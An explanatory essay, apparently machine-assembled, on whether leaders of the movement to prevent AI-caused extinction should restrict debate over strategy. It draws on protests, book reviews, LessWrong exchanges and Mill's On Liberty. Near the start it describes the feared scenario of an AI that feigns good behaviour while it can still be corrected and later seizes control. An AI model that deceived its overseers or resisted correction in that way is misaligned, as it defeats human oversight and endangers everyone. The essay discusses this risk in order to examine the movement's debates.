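# Should leaders of the movement to prevent human extinction from AI restrict debate about strategy?

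## Who leads the movement and what restricting debate can mean

The movement to prevent human extinction from AI is a loose collection of researchers, campaigners, donors and writers who think advanced AI could kill everyone. Most of them call the cause "AI safety". No one is in charge of the whole movement, and its members disagree about which strategy would most reduce the risk: a treaty, regulation, technical research, careful people inside the AI companies, or protest. They also disagree about how openly to argue over strategy. Some want the movement's leaders to ask for restraint in debate, or even impose it, so that the movement can act together. Others think a movement that stops criticising its own plans will end up with bad ones.

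The usual fear is that someone will build an AI system that can make and carry out plans better than people can, with goals slightly different from the ones its makers intended. The system would behave well while its makers could still correct it, because correction would interfere with its goals. Later it would take control, because power helps with almost any goal. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, seven accepted this story to some degree and two rejected it. The other eight may not have discussed it, as not every interview covered every subject. Some worried more about extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human control. All 17 already took the risk at least somewhat seriously. Skepticism is more common outside the movement. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on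 humanity*, most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species.

People who accept the claim often think that only a few years remain. A short timeline is a reason to restrict debate, because long arguments use up scarce time, but also a reason to allow it, because the movement would have no time to try again if it chose the wrong strategy.

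### The strategies in dispute

Most of the protest groups want a pause, a halt to the development of more capable AI systems, usually by law or treaty, but not all of them want the same kind. Stop the AI Race, a campaign led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, has asked the head of every major AI company to promise to pause if all the others credibly do the same, as The Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reported. By November the campaign was also asking for a treaty between the United States and China to ban superintelligence, AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities. A former software engineer at its San Francisco rally explained to reporters that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI pulls ahead, and if only the United States slows down, China pulls ahead. The Greek news site enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»* adds that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already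 proposed a draft agreement in May, along the lines of the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

Regulation can stop well short of this. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a law that requires risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on the speed of development. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build the technology first, its benefits are large, and he believes that companies can build it safely.

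Fewer people oppose technical research. When the interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked experts what might avert a disaster, technical solutions were among the most common answers. The experts were most enthusiastic about interpretability (working out what a model is doing from its internal computations), testing a model's behaviour from outside, and research on governance.

But much of that research happens inside the companies that build the systems. Amodei defends Anthropic's existence with what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits choose Anthropic because of it, they tell the companies they turned down, and those companies take an interest in the practice too. He concedes that the effect is stronger for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Critics warn of "safetywashing", in which a company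 points to its safety staff and carries on as before. In September 2026 protesters in San Francisco called on employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to leave their jobs, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). Criticism of strategy in this movement is therefore quite often criticism of somebody's job, because some members see researchers who are carrying out another part of the movement's plan as the problem.

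Protesters also disagree about how far to go. Some groups hold only lawful marches, while others accept arrest. On 2 December, Elliot Callender, aged 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters (Pho, 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*). According to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, he wants the company to stop using AI to improve AI and to put its money into lobbying for a treaty.

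### Leaders without command

The movement's leaders are the people whose decisions shape what others in it can say or do. They hold very different kinds of power, but nobody can give orders to the movement as a whole.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, leads mostly through ideas: its president Nate Soares and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title protesters now carry on placards. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the philanthropy of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and one of the movement's main sources of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes grants, largely from the fortune of Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. PauseAI campaigns for a pause and forbids its members to break the law. PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore founded and directs, welcomes people with any kind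 of worry about AI provided they accept its proposed solutions. Stop AI uses the civil disobedience that PauseAI rules out. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays popular video makers to explain the danger to their audiences. And the moderators of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where the movement has long argued with itself, decide which posts stay up and how harshly people may write. (Effective altruism is a community that tries to do the most good with its resources, and it has supplied much of the movement's money and staff.)

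A restriction imposed by any one of these leaders applies only to what that leader controls. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) recounts that two Stop AI activists, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, met through PauseAI and found that they shared an interest in direct action, which PauseAI does not allow. They took the idea to a new organisation, so PauseAI's rule did not keep civil disobedience out of the movement. Donors' restrictions are harder to escape. Wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the cause over the past decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A campaigner who dislikes one group's rules can start another group, but a donor such as Dustin Moskovitz is harder to replace.

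### What a restriction is, and what it restricts

Restricting debate is any use of influence to reduce criticism or discussion of strategy. The term covers such different acts that a good argument for one may not support another.

The mildest way for a leader to restrict debate is to make a request. A prominent writer might ask colleagues to raise doubts about a treaty campaign only in private until a vote is over, and someone who ignores the request loses a little goodwill. Message discipline is firmer, because an organisation limits its public statements to a few agreed points and leaves out disagreements. One version is bipartisan messaging, which Felix de Simone, the organising director of PauseAI US, wants because he has watched climate change become a party issue in the United States (Transformer, *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*). Moderators can enforce forum rules by deleting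 a post or banning its writer, though the writer can still publish elsewhere.

A refused grant can end a project. It is also the hardest restriction to detect, because funders often reject applications for ordinary reasons and an applicant may never learn whether her opinions played a part. Expulsion or dismissal removes a person from an organisation. A contract that forbids criticism is probably the most far-reaching restriction, because it can bind people after they leave and a company can threaten to enforce it in court.

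This ordering is rough. A request from the person who pays the listener's salary is not much of a request.

Restrictions also differ in what they cover. Suppose a researcher thinks that the campaign for a US–China treaty is a mistake. A rule about content would stop her from arguing this at all. A rule about manner would let her argue it as long as she didn't call the organisers frauds. A rule about place might allow the argument on a forum but not at a rally, and a rule about audience might let her tell colleagues but not journalists or congressional staff. Place and audience are easy to confuse because insiders do much of their talking on pages that anyone can read. For example, after the April 2026 attack on the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, press reports included a count of the suspect's messages on PauseAI's public chat server.

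Some real cases are hard to classify. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the Center objected to the connotation of such statements, while Sherman said he regretted his language and had meant that the public would reasonably want AI shut down. On his account, he lost the job over the manner of his statements, but anyone who took them literally would say it was over their content. PauseAI's ban on illegal acts is borderline for a different reason. It limits what members do, and it restricts debate only if members may not argue against the ban.

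### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

For most of its history the movement tried to persuade a small number of experts and officials. Transformer calls this the "inside game" and credits it with real results, among them President Biden's executive order on AI in 2023, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. Several did not last. President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU has put back some of the act's duties. There were complaints from within as well: the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* reached no consensus about the movement's mistakes, but common themes included insularity, too little independent thought and support for the leading AI companies. (Another was the advocacy of an unhelpful pause, so the complaints don't all point the same way.)

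The movement now spends much more of its effort on the general public. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who long treated mass persuasion as a distraction, have turned to it. ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, while a single paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million. Protests are still small. Stop the AI Race drew at most a couple of hundred people in San Francisco in March, about 400 in July and around 150 in November. But the movement has gained a wider range of allies, many of whom joined for reasons other than extinction. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists ControlAI and PauseAI alongside a teachers' union and the Congress of Christian Leaders, and Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the page for a protest on 20 October, names nurses and climate groups among its partners.

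The movement still disagrees about whether this is wise. The researcher and writer Anton Leicht thinks that expert credibility and vague public sympathy for regulation are the cause's best assets, and that a clumsy popular campaign could waste both. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies, in Transformer, that Congress will deal with AI regardless and that the organised groups that take part will shape the law. Leicht made his case in public posts, which the campaigners' opponents can also read. When the movement argued mainly on its own forums, the readers were mostly participants in the debate. Now they include legislators, unions and the staff of political committees that AI investors fund.

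In the autumn, the heads of the AI companies began to ask for limits themselves. Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. On 30 November, Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, adds that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. It also notes that no new laws had passed in the eleven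 weeks after Amodei's first essay. Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

The movement therefore has a chance to get a law passed, and an awkward ally in Amodei, who wants AI to slow down but opposes a pause. Campaigners for a pause can praise him for wanting a slowdown or attack him for opposing a pause, and no one can decide for all of them. Some have already chosen. Two days after Amodei's second essay, for example, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the "top" in Anthropic's race to the top was still woefully inadequate.

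### Three positions and four questions

Advocates of restraint want leaders to discourage public attacks on allies because they think quarrels waste effort and give opponents material to use just when lawmakers are listening. Advocates of openness answer that nobody yet knows which strategy works, so a leader who quiets criticism may well be protecting a mistake. A third group wants rules that allow free argument in some places, limit it in others and perhaps exclude a few subjects entirely.

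Four questions divide them, and a person could consistently hold almost any combination of answers. One is whether dissent, meaning open disagreement with a strategy that leaders or most members favour, leads groups to better decisions. It might expose errors, or it might only delay a sound choice. Another is whether visible disagreement reduces support for a movement. If voters and legislators barely notice the quarrels, the case for restraint is much weaker.

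It is also unclear whether some ideas are too dangerous to discuss at all. Violence is the main example, and people who want open debate about treaties and jobs at AI companies may still want to ban discussion of it.

Leaders' power may also silence people when no leader has asked for silence. Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the movement's most influential donors, were also early investors in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised that company's safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was a real risk of people in the movement being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reticent about solutions that would hurt them. He may be right about the reticence, but his remark doesn't establish the cause. Some people go easy on Anthropic because they think its strategy is the best available. Others may do so because they fear losing a grant or a job,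 and it is very hard to tell from outside which reason applies.

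## The case for holding back criticism of allies

The people who have argued most openly for restraint were admirers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, not donors or company employees. In the book, published on 16 September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques and understanding would kill everyone, and that governments should agree to halt large-scale AI development. Within days, much of the movement was reviewing it.

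Most of these reviewers took the danger seriously, but many had complaints. Clara Collier, in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, objected that the book barely mentions the idea that AI systems will improve themselves explosively fast, although she thought the rest of its argument depended on it. The reviewer in Transformer's *Book Review* thought the book should be a wake-up call but found it a chore to read. Others wanted it to be longer or shorter, or disliked its comparison of AI training with human evolution.

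Several of the book's defenders lost patience with its critics. In *The title is reasonable*, Raemon (2025) suspected that most critics would not really disagree with the central claim if they paid attention to what Yudkowsky and Soares had written. Another LessWrong user, in a review of the reviews, compared the risk from AI with risks the user had personally taken: about a 1 in 800 chance of dying from riding a motorcycle for a year, and about 1 in 10,000 from sailing across an ocean. Almost everyone the user knew in AI put the chance of a catastrophe above 1 in 20. The user thought people who believe that should first say that the situation is insane, and can then add that they are more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares.

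The writer's model was the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, a joint statement in which the United States and China set out their disagreements but built on the points they shared. "Building a coalition doesn't look like suppressing disagreements," the writer said in the post. The writer was asking critics to put shared points first, which they could do without dropping any objections, but other defenders of the book were less gentle.

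### Choosing what to stress

One commenter answered the post with a parable. A prisoner of war tells his friend that he has overheard the guards planning to march the prisoners out at dawn on Thursday, make them dig a ditch and shoot them in the back. The friend scoffs. He says the guards would surely aim for the head, which is more reliable, and would have no need for a ditch when they could leave the bodies to the jackals. Friday also seems likelier to him than Thursday. The commenter concluded that the friend makes some good points and is "obviously, off his rocker".

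The argument behind the parable starts from the fair point that a commitment to honesty doesn't settle which true things to say. A book reviewer who writes only true sentences must still choose how much space to give the book's errors and its merits, and how forcefully to describe each. The commenter thought that many people in the movement made such choices out of a taste for looking discerning, and proposed that they instead follow a strict order of priorities, first saying only what is true, and then choosing among true things the ones that help people survive.

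This is the commenter's corrected version. The commenter had first written of being willing to let one's mind "take a few stray bullets" to win in politics, and then promised that the movement could win without giving up its integrity. Another reader pointed out that the two didn't fit together. The commenter agreed that the comment was badly worded, and said the movement should give up certain habits that people mistake for truthfulness, such as never appearing to rally round anything.

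The corrected argument is right that emphasis is a choice, but readers treat emphasis as evidence. Suppose ten reviewers doubt the authors' near-certainty and each leaves the doubt to the last line. A congressional aide who reads all ten will conclude that the experts are nearly certain, though no reviewer has written anything false. An honest reviewer therefore has to consider the overall impression she leaves, as well as whether each sentence is true. The same duty counts against a reviewer who thinks extinction is a serious possibility but spends 90% of her review on the book's faults, which is how one reader described many of the reviews. The duty is a reason for reviewers on both sides to match their emphasis more closely to their views, but not for either side to stay silent.

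The parable also depends on the objections making no difference to what the prisoners should do. (One does make a difference, because if the guards are coming on Friday, the prisoners have an extra night to escape.) Some complaints about the book were similarly inconsequential, but others were about strategy. Ryan Greenblatt is a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control. He expects that companies will have a huge amount of labour from less capable AI systems before anyone builds superintelligence, and that if those systems are trustworthy enough, they could work out how to make their successors safe. If he is right, careful technical work on the earlier systems might avert disaster, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think such work will almost certainly be insufficient and that a halt is necessary.

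Collier's review also objected to the book's strategy, saying that its plan to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips without international monitoring would tank the global economy. One defender of the book replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the book's initials) that eight such chips cost over $200,000 and that most people would never notice the rule. A legislator deciding on a treaty needs to hear that exchange. The same defender welcomed critics' arguments over the details, and praised two critical reviews, by the bloggers Scott Alexander and Peter Wildeford, for debating them without losing sight of the big picture.

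In the debate under Raemon's post, one critic, Greenblatt, even moved towards the position he had criticised. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told him that nobody was likely to get so much safety research out of AI systems without first slowing down. Greenblatt still thought it possible, but he admitted that he had never properly analysed whether safety research could keep pace, that some examples had turned out worse than he expected, and that he would probably raise his estimate of the risk. He would have had less reason to examine the question if he had kept his objection to himself out of loyalty.

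Another commenter argued that someone who gives extinction a 5% or 20% chance should sound the alarm as loudly as MIRI, or perhaps three-quarters as loudly, but not a fifth as loudly, because the need for alarm doesn't fall in proportion to the probability. This seems right about warnings but is less convincing about policy, since a person at 5% might gladly support safety testing and still think a worldwide ban would sacrifice too much. A different reader objected that someone who sees a 30% chance of dystopia and someone who is 98% sure of doom disagree about fundamentals, and that treating them as one camp does no good.

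Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, took a position between them in a comment on Raemon's post. He thought a figure above 98% was unreasonable, but one above 20% was easy to defend and high enough to justify many of the same actions. He worried that thoughtful readers would find the overconfidence easy to attack and would reject the rest of the message too, though he still thought the book probably did more good than harm. The commenter with the parable had already conceded that such critics might be right about what persuades the public, and complained only that they were far too confident and too negative about it. Alexander has noticed that the moderates and MIRI both believe what they say, and that each also thinks its own tone is more persuasive.

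### What outsiders hear

Soares was more concerned with the audience. When an expert says "I disagree" with the book, he argued, onlookers can easily think she is denying that the current situation is reckless. Often she means only that a certain technical plan has a fair chance of working, where the authors think it has almost none, and she would agree that a sane world would stop the whole race.

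In a post on X that Raemon copied into the discussion, Soares found it weird for people to say that the technology they are making has a 25% chance of killing everyone without adding that the world would be better off if everyone, including them, was stopped. He urged them to add this, and thought they could do so without hypocrisy while continuing their work if they believed they had better odds than the next company.

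The danger he described is real, because even specialists make this mistake. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, wrote a short critical review of the book, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI published a reply. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, thought Bensinger had described MacAskill's views so badly that he asked whether Bensinger had really not understood them. Shlegeris pointed out that MacAskill is worried about an AI takeover and wants to avert it, including by regulation. Bensinger answered that he had mostly relied on the short review. If someone who works on the problem full time can underestimate how worried a critic of the book is, so can a senator's staff. This is only one case, though, and Shlegeris would probably blame Bensinger more than the review.

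Soares asked only that people with a broad audience state the shared alarm along with their disagreement. Although he had the most to gain from quieter critics, he disclaimed "any social pressure that people should avoid mentioning or discussing their disagreements", which he thought would be silly. He also didn't want allies to pretend that the book represented them. He admitted that it was hard to complain about the misreading without sounding as if he were telling people to shut up.

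Drake Thomas, who took part in the same discussion, accepted the remedy for writing aimed at the general public. He said that on LessWrong he doesn't keep repeating that it would be nice if everyone stopped, just as he doesn't keep repeating that two and two make four. Among people who simply find AI exciting, he argues that it is insanely dangerous and hardly mentions his hopes.

Only someone who believes the extra sentence can honestly include it. Soares's request included that condition, but people could easily drop it when repeating the request. A critic who wants AI to slow down, but thinks a complete halt would do more harm than good, could not honestly say that the world would be better off if everyone were stopped. If readers came to expect the sentence from every ally, critics who left it out would look disloyal. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, wanted to avoid even mild pressure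 of this sort. He thought it important that people stay free to say that the title's claim seems unreasonable and that the book had failed to convince them of it.

### Many strategies at once

In April 2026 Alexander made a different case, this time as a moderate asking advocates of a pause to hold back their criticism. Alexander writes a widely read blog, has given out grants for AI safety, and puts the chance of disaster below 25%. He was answering a post by Bensinger that criticised how effective altruists talk about AI.

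Alexander wrote that every option was bad and unlikely to work, so he could think of nothing better than "a portfolio of all the different desperate hard strategies", in the hope that one would succeed. He thought most of the field was carrying out this plan admirably. But he believed that MIRI and a few people around PauseAI were trying to sabotage every other strategy to force people into theirs. He supported their campaign in theory but hesitated to help, because he feared they would use any support for "knifing other safety advocates" while Sam Altman went on building AI.

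Alexander also thought that if the critics had prevailed, Anthropic would not exist, no safety-minded people would have joined the AI companies, and the race would be between xAI, Meta and OpenAI, with hardly any safety research at any of them. He thought the world would have gained perhaps two years. He considered those years worthless because he believed the time that matters is between when people recognize the danger and when it arrives, and he expected both to be delayed equally.

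A portfolio of strategies is a good idea when the strategies don't damage each other. Suppose, with invented figures, that two strategies each have a 10% chance of preventing extinction and that neither affects the other. Pursuing both gives a 19% chance that at least one works. Now suppose that the second strategy has only a 2% chance and, because it speeds up the race, lowers the first one's chance to 5%. Pursuing both then gives about a 7% chance, compared with 10% for the first alone. Many pause advocates see Anthropic as roughly this kind of second strategy. If they are right, their criticism of Anthropic improves the portfolio.

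Shlegeris raised a related objection, though he had no wish to defend Bensinger, whose post he considered a collection of straw men. He agreed that some people at PauseAI and MIRI attack other safety work in foolish and counterproductive ways. But he thought they did so because they sincerely believe that the other strategies are bad or that the people carrying them out are corrupt, not as a ploy to force anyone into their strategy. He added that MIRI puts very little of its effort into such attacks and almost all of it into warning people and arguing for a pause, which he generally favours.

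A leader could more reasonably ask a saboteur to stop than ask a sincere critic to, because the saboteur can stop without giving up any belief. The critic would have to hide her judgement that an ally is making extinction more likely. She would probably do so only if someone first persuaded her that she was wrong, which takes an argument.

Alexander accepted much of this. He withdrew his claim that MIRI had a communications strategy of undermining effective altruists. He had seen several of MIRI's communications staff make such attacks and assumed they spoke for the institute. Yudkowsky said they did not, and Alexander apologised. He also mostly accepted that he should aim his complaint only at PauseAI, Bensinger and perhaps Yudkowsky, but he did not withdraw the idea of the portfolio.

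His post itself attacked an ally. He wrote that any criticism of his side's caution should begin by acknowledging that MIRI was "directly responsible for all of our current problems", because it had introduced DeepMind's founders to their funders and drawn Altman and Elon Musk into AI. Shlegeris called this quite unfair. Both men were trying to correct what they saw as a damaging mistake, and neither thought solidarity required him to keep quiet about it.

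Alexander had counted among the portfolio's benefits the billions behind Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. A reader replied that, as far as he knew, the company had never published anything about how it would advance alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. Alexander had already admitted to having no useful knowledge on the subject. If the movement discourages this kind of criticism, it can't tell how much to put into each part of the portfolio.

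Both sides claim to favor diversification. Bensinger accused MacAskill of wanting humanity to rely on a single strategy. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill answered that Yudkowsky and Soares were closer to doing that, while he preferred to try everything.

### When decisions cannot wait

All these arguments are stronger if only a few years remain. A movement that argues until it is certain may still be arguing when someone builds superintelligence, which would amount to having chosen to do nothing. One defender of the book applied this argument to the "scout mindset", the ideal, held by many on LessWrong, of trying to see what is true instead of defending a side. The commenter wrote that people who think this ideal excuses them from ever fighting will end up with "a precise model of how you're going to die" and no part in preventing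 it.

But the movement can act before it settles its arguments. Greenblatt can study AI systems and Soares can campaign for a treaty while they disagree about whose work is worth doing. Debate uses up their time and goodwill, and the time matters if little is left, but it doesn't stop either kind of work.

Delay does more harm when many people have to act together by a certain date. On a small scale, this happens with a book launch. Within days of publication, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was seventh on a New York Times bestseller list, and journalists who might never look at the subject again were deciding what to make of it. A hostile review from an ally probably did more harm that week than it would have done two months later. The same applies on a larger scale to a vote in Congress. In such cases urgency is a decent reason to postpone a criticism, but the postponement needs an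 end date, because there will always be another vote to wait for.

Holding back criticism is also easier to justify when the movement can reverse the decision. If campaigners choose a poor slogan, they can change it next month, so they lose little by going ahead and arguing later. But the terms of a treaty might last for decades, so anyone who thinks the terms are wrong has to object before governments sign. A short deadline makes that objection more urgent.

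Another LessWrong commenter, responding to a public airing of grievances about strategy, warned that "polarization seems much easier to create than to undo" and called infighting a major cause of movements failing. The claim about infighting needs evidence from other movements, but the one about polarization is plausible without it. The difficulty of undoing polarization matters more when time is short, because allies who fall out in 2026 may not reconcile before the crucial decisions. The commenter still thought that each of the rival strategies deserved its own post and discussion, and that critics should generally talk to each other directly, carefully and nicely.

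### Who has to adjust

In September 2025, nearly all the requests for restraint went to moderates. Defenders of the book asked them to state their agreement before their doubts, and hardly anyone asked Yudkowsky and Soares to do the same. One commenter said that authors who wanted to build on areas of agreement might have chosen a different title, but then partly retracted this because volunteering a view differs from commenting on someone else's work. The rest of the objection stood. People were pressing those who disagreed to stick to points of agreement, without acknowledging, let alone justifying, that they asked this of only one side.

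Soares replied that he had never tried to speak for everyone. He said a weaker title would have made sense for a statement of the movement's common ground, but he and Yudkowsky had set out the situation as they saw it, and he thought the world would be better off if everybody did so. This is a good defence of the title, but it defends the reviewers equally well, since they were also setting out the situation as they saw it. Another admirer of the book likewise argued that because Soares and Yudkowsky had deliberately not written something for the whole community to rally behind, it made little sense to scold the community for failing to rally.

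By April 2026 the roles had reversed, and Alexander was asking pause advocates to stop attacking moderates. Each camp thought the other's criticism did more damage than its own. A fair request would apply to both. Moderates who think the AI race is reckless would say so plainly, and pause advocates would stop assuming without evidence that everyone at an AI company is corrupt.

Soares had already offered to keep his half of such a bargain. He wrote that when he comments on someone else's views, it would be good of him to begin with the most important points, which for most audiences are the points of agreement. He asked people to call him out if he failed to do this.

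## The case for open debate about strategy

Nobody has ever prevented an extinction of this kind, so the movement's leaders, unlike a surgeon whose patients have recovered, have no record of success that would justify deferring to them. The heads of AI safety organisations can point to laws, institutes and research papers, but no one can yet tell whether these lowered the chance of extinction.

Even the movement's supporters disagree about its record so far. In 2022 Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that believers in AI safety had started the best AI companies for the sake of safety. One of DeepMind's founders had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. The press had introduced OpenAI as Elon Musk's attempt to stop AI from destroying the world. Anthropic had raised $580 million, mostly from people in and around effective altruism who believed its promises of caution. Rob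 Bensinger of MIRI now calls Open Philanthropy's support for OpenAI a disaster, while Alexander thinks the world is better off with Anthropic in it. When such well-informed people disagree about whether the movement's biggest projects helped, its leaders have little basis for treating any question of strategy as settled.

### Mill's argument

The classic defence of open debate is the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, published in 1859. Mill begins with the possibility that the unpopular opinion is true. "All silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility," he writes. He objects to people deciding a question for everyone else without letting them hear the other side, not to their feeling sure of the answer.

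Mill agreed that people have to act on their best judgement even though they might be wrong, but he thought they were justified in acting on an opinion only if it had survived criticism. Supporters of a plan have a reason to rely on it if critics were free to attack it and failed to refute it, but the critics' silence is no evidence for the plan if someone asked them to stay quiet.

Mill also anticipated a more modest defence of silence, in which a leader claims only that the criticism is harmful, not that it is false. He replied that "the usefulness of an opinion is itself matter of opinion", and just as open to dispute as the opinion itself. This is probably the part of the chapter that applies best to the movement. A leader who asks a researcher to stop criticising the campaign for a treaty usually says that the criticism will put off legislators, and seldom claims that the treaty is sure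 to work. But people in the movement disagree about whether criticism will put legislators off. They also disagree about whether the treaty is a good idea, and so about whether that would be a bad thing.

In the rest of the chapter, Mill defended hearing opinions that are partly or wholly wrong. He thought that rival doctrines often each contain part of the truth, and that people find the part they are missing only by listening to the side they reject. Ryan Greenblatt hopes that trustworthy AI systems will do safety research, and Oliver Habryka replies that nobody will get much of it without first slowing down. They could both be right, in which case a good plan needs both a slowdown and safety research by AI systems. Mill also argued that even when the accepted view is entirely correct, people who never hear it challenged forget the reasons for it. A campaigner who has never had to answer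 the charge that limits on AI chips would wreck the economy may first hear it from a hostile senator.

Mill worried about social pressure as well as the law. He thought that disapproval leads people to disguise their opinions or stop trying to spread them, even though it doesn't destroy those opinions. Social pressure is the only power most of the movement's leaders have. However, Mill was defending a person's freedom to speak in society at large, and he didn't argue that every campaign must publish its opponents' views. A group that wants a treaty can reasonably employ spokespeople who want one too.

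His argument also has a weakness when time is short. Mill admitted that persecution often succeeds, but he took comfort in the idea that people will keep rediscovering a suppressed truth, perhaps over centuries, until an age tolerates it. People who expect superintelligence within a few years can't rely on that. Open debate may not correct a mistake in time, but restricting debate makes correction even less likely.

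### Saying what one thinks

Bensinger made a different argument for openness in April 2026, in the post that led Alexander to complain about attacks on allies. He wrote that "society depends on people blurting out their views pretty regularly", or at least on people having agendas that others can easily understand, such as making money. When an executive tells a senator that a rule would hurt business, she knows roughly how much to discount what he says. She has more trouble interpreting a safety expert who privately expects AI to kill everyone but talks about some smaller danger because he guesses it will be better received. If enough experts do this, the senator can't learn from them how worried to be.

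Bensinger blamed effective altruism for spreading the habit. He thought Dario Amodei and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people" (people around the funder Open Philanthropy) had encouraged everyone worried about AI to play down their concerns to avoid looking alarmist. The aim was to gain allies and influence to use when an important opportunity came. Bensinger wanted experts to either give their actual views more or less in full or leave the conversation.

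A habit of hiding one's real views to protect one's reputation would also restrict debate about strategy. Suppose an adviser thinks a treaty is worth seeking but, for fear of looking naive, says it is impossible. Her colleagues can't examine her reasoning because she hasn't told them what it is.

Buck Shlegeris, who knows many of the people Bensinger seemed to be describing, denied that they behaved this way. He said he had never felt pressure from them to play down his concerns. He had often discussed whether MIRI should have more influence, and the main objection was that MIRI holds mistaken views and argues for them badly, not that it is open about the danger. Alexander had also seen very little dishonesty or even shyness. He quoted Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, who said that he constantly tells people the situation is terrifying, and that the world would probably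 pause AI development if everyone thought as he does.

Shlegeris did agree that some effective altruists are evasive about their beliefs. He also thought two of Bensinger's other charges were fairly accurate about Anthropic, namely that its leaders won't speculate about dangers they can't yet observe, and that they demand proof that governments can coordinate but don't demand proof that AI can be made safe.

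Habryka partly supported Bensinger. He admitted that the post caricatured its targets somewhat, but he thought it described Anthropic's leaders reasonably well, and probably also the current heads of Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Shlegeris had mostly been defending researchers who had worked on AI at Open Philanthropy around 2022 and had since left. He and Habryka were therefore partly talking about different people, so both could be right.

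They also disagreed about what some of the same people had said. Habryka remembered Ajeya Cotra, a former Open Philanthropy researcher, saying things a few years earlier that resembled Bensinger's charge about playing down concerns. Another participant did not remember her saying anything like that. Both asked ChatGPT to search her writing, but disagreed about whether it had found anything. Habryka offered to look for quotations himself, but he was only about 75% confident that the remarks were written down anywhere.

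The evidence that leaders taught people to hide their fears is weak. Shlegeris's account is first-hand, whereas Habryka was partly guessing at what powerful people believe. But Shlegeris runs an organisation, speaks bluntly and agrees with the Open Philanthropy researchers about a lot. A junior employee who thinks their strategy is wrong might have had a different experience. Some written evidence also supports Shlegeris. A member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team wrote that people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should be encouraged to argue this "loudly and repeatedly". He added that most of the concrete progress had come from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes.

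Bensinger withdrew part of what he had said. He apologised for seeming to criticise all of Open Philanthropy's staff, many of whom he considered very reasonable, and for mixing his own sarcastic criticisms into what looked like summaries of other people's views. He also regretted publishing the post separately without explaining that he had written it as a quick reply to someone who asked why he thought effective altruism was only about 55% likely to have reduced the risk from AI.

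Bensinger did not withdraw the complaint, although he was unsure how to divide the blame and thought that MIRI might deserve some of it. He also proposed a better test of candour than whether a leader has ever said anything frightening: what an uninformed person would learn from a company's average statement, counting the most prominent statements most heavily. Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, but he had done so in an interview when asked for a number. Bensinger pointed out that Amodei had called the long-term risks "abstract and distant" when speaking to lawmakers, although he expected very powerful AI within a few years. This is the easiest of Bensinger's charges to check, because it concerns public statements and not private motives.

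### Soares on courage

Bensinger's colleague Nate Soares had already argued that plain speech also works better. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he described a dinner where he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what really worried them. The boldest of them suggested that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were much bigger. He feared that AI systems would improve themselves until they wiped out humanity, and he thought this could begin in as little as three years.

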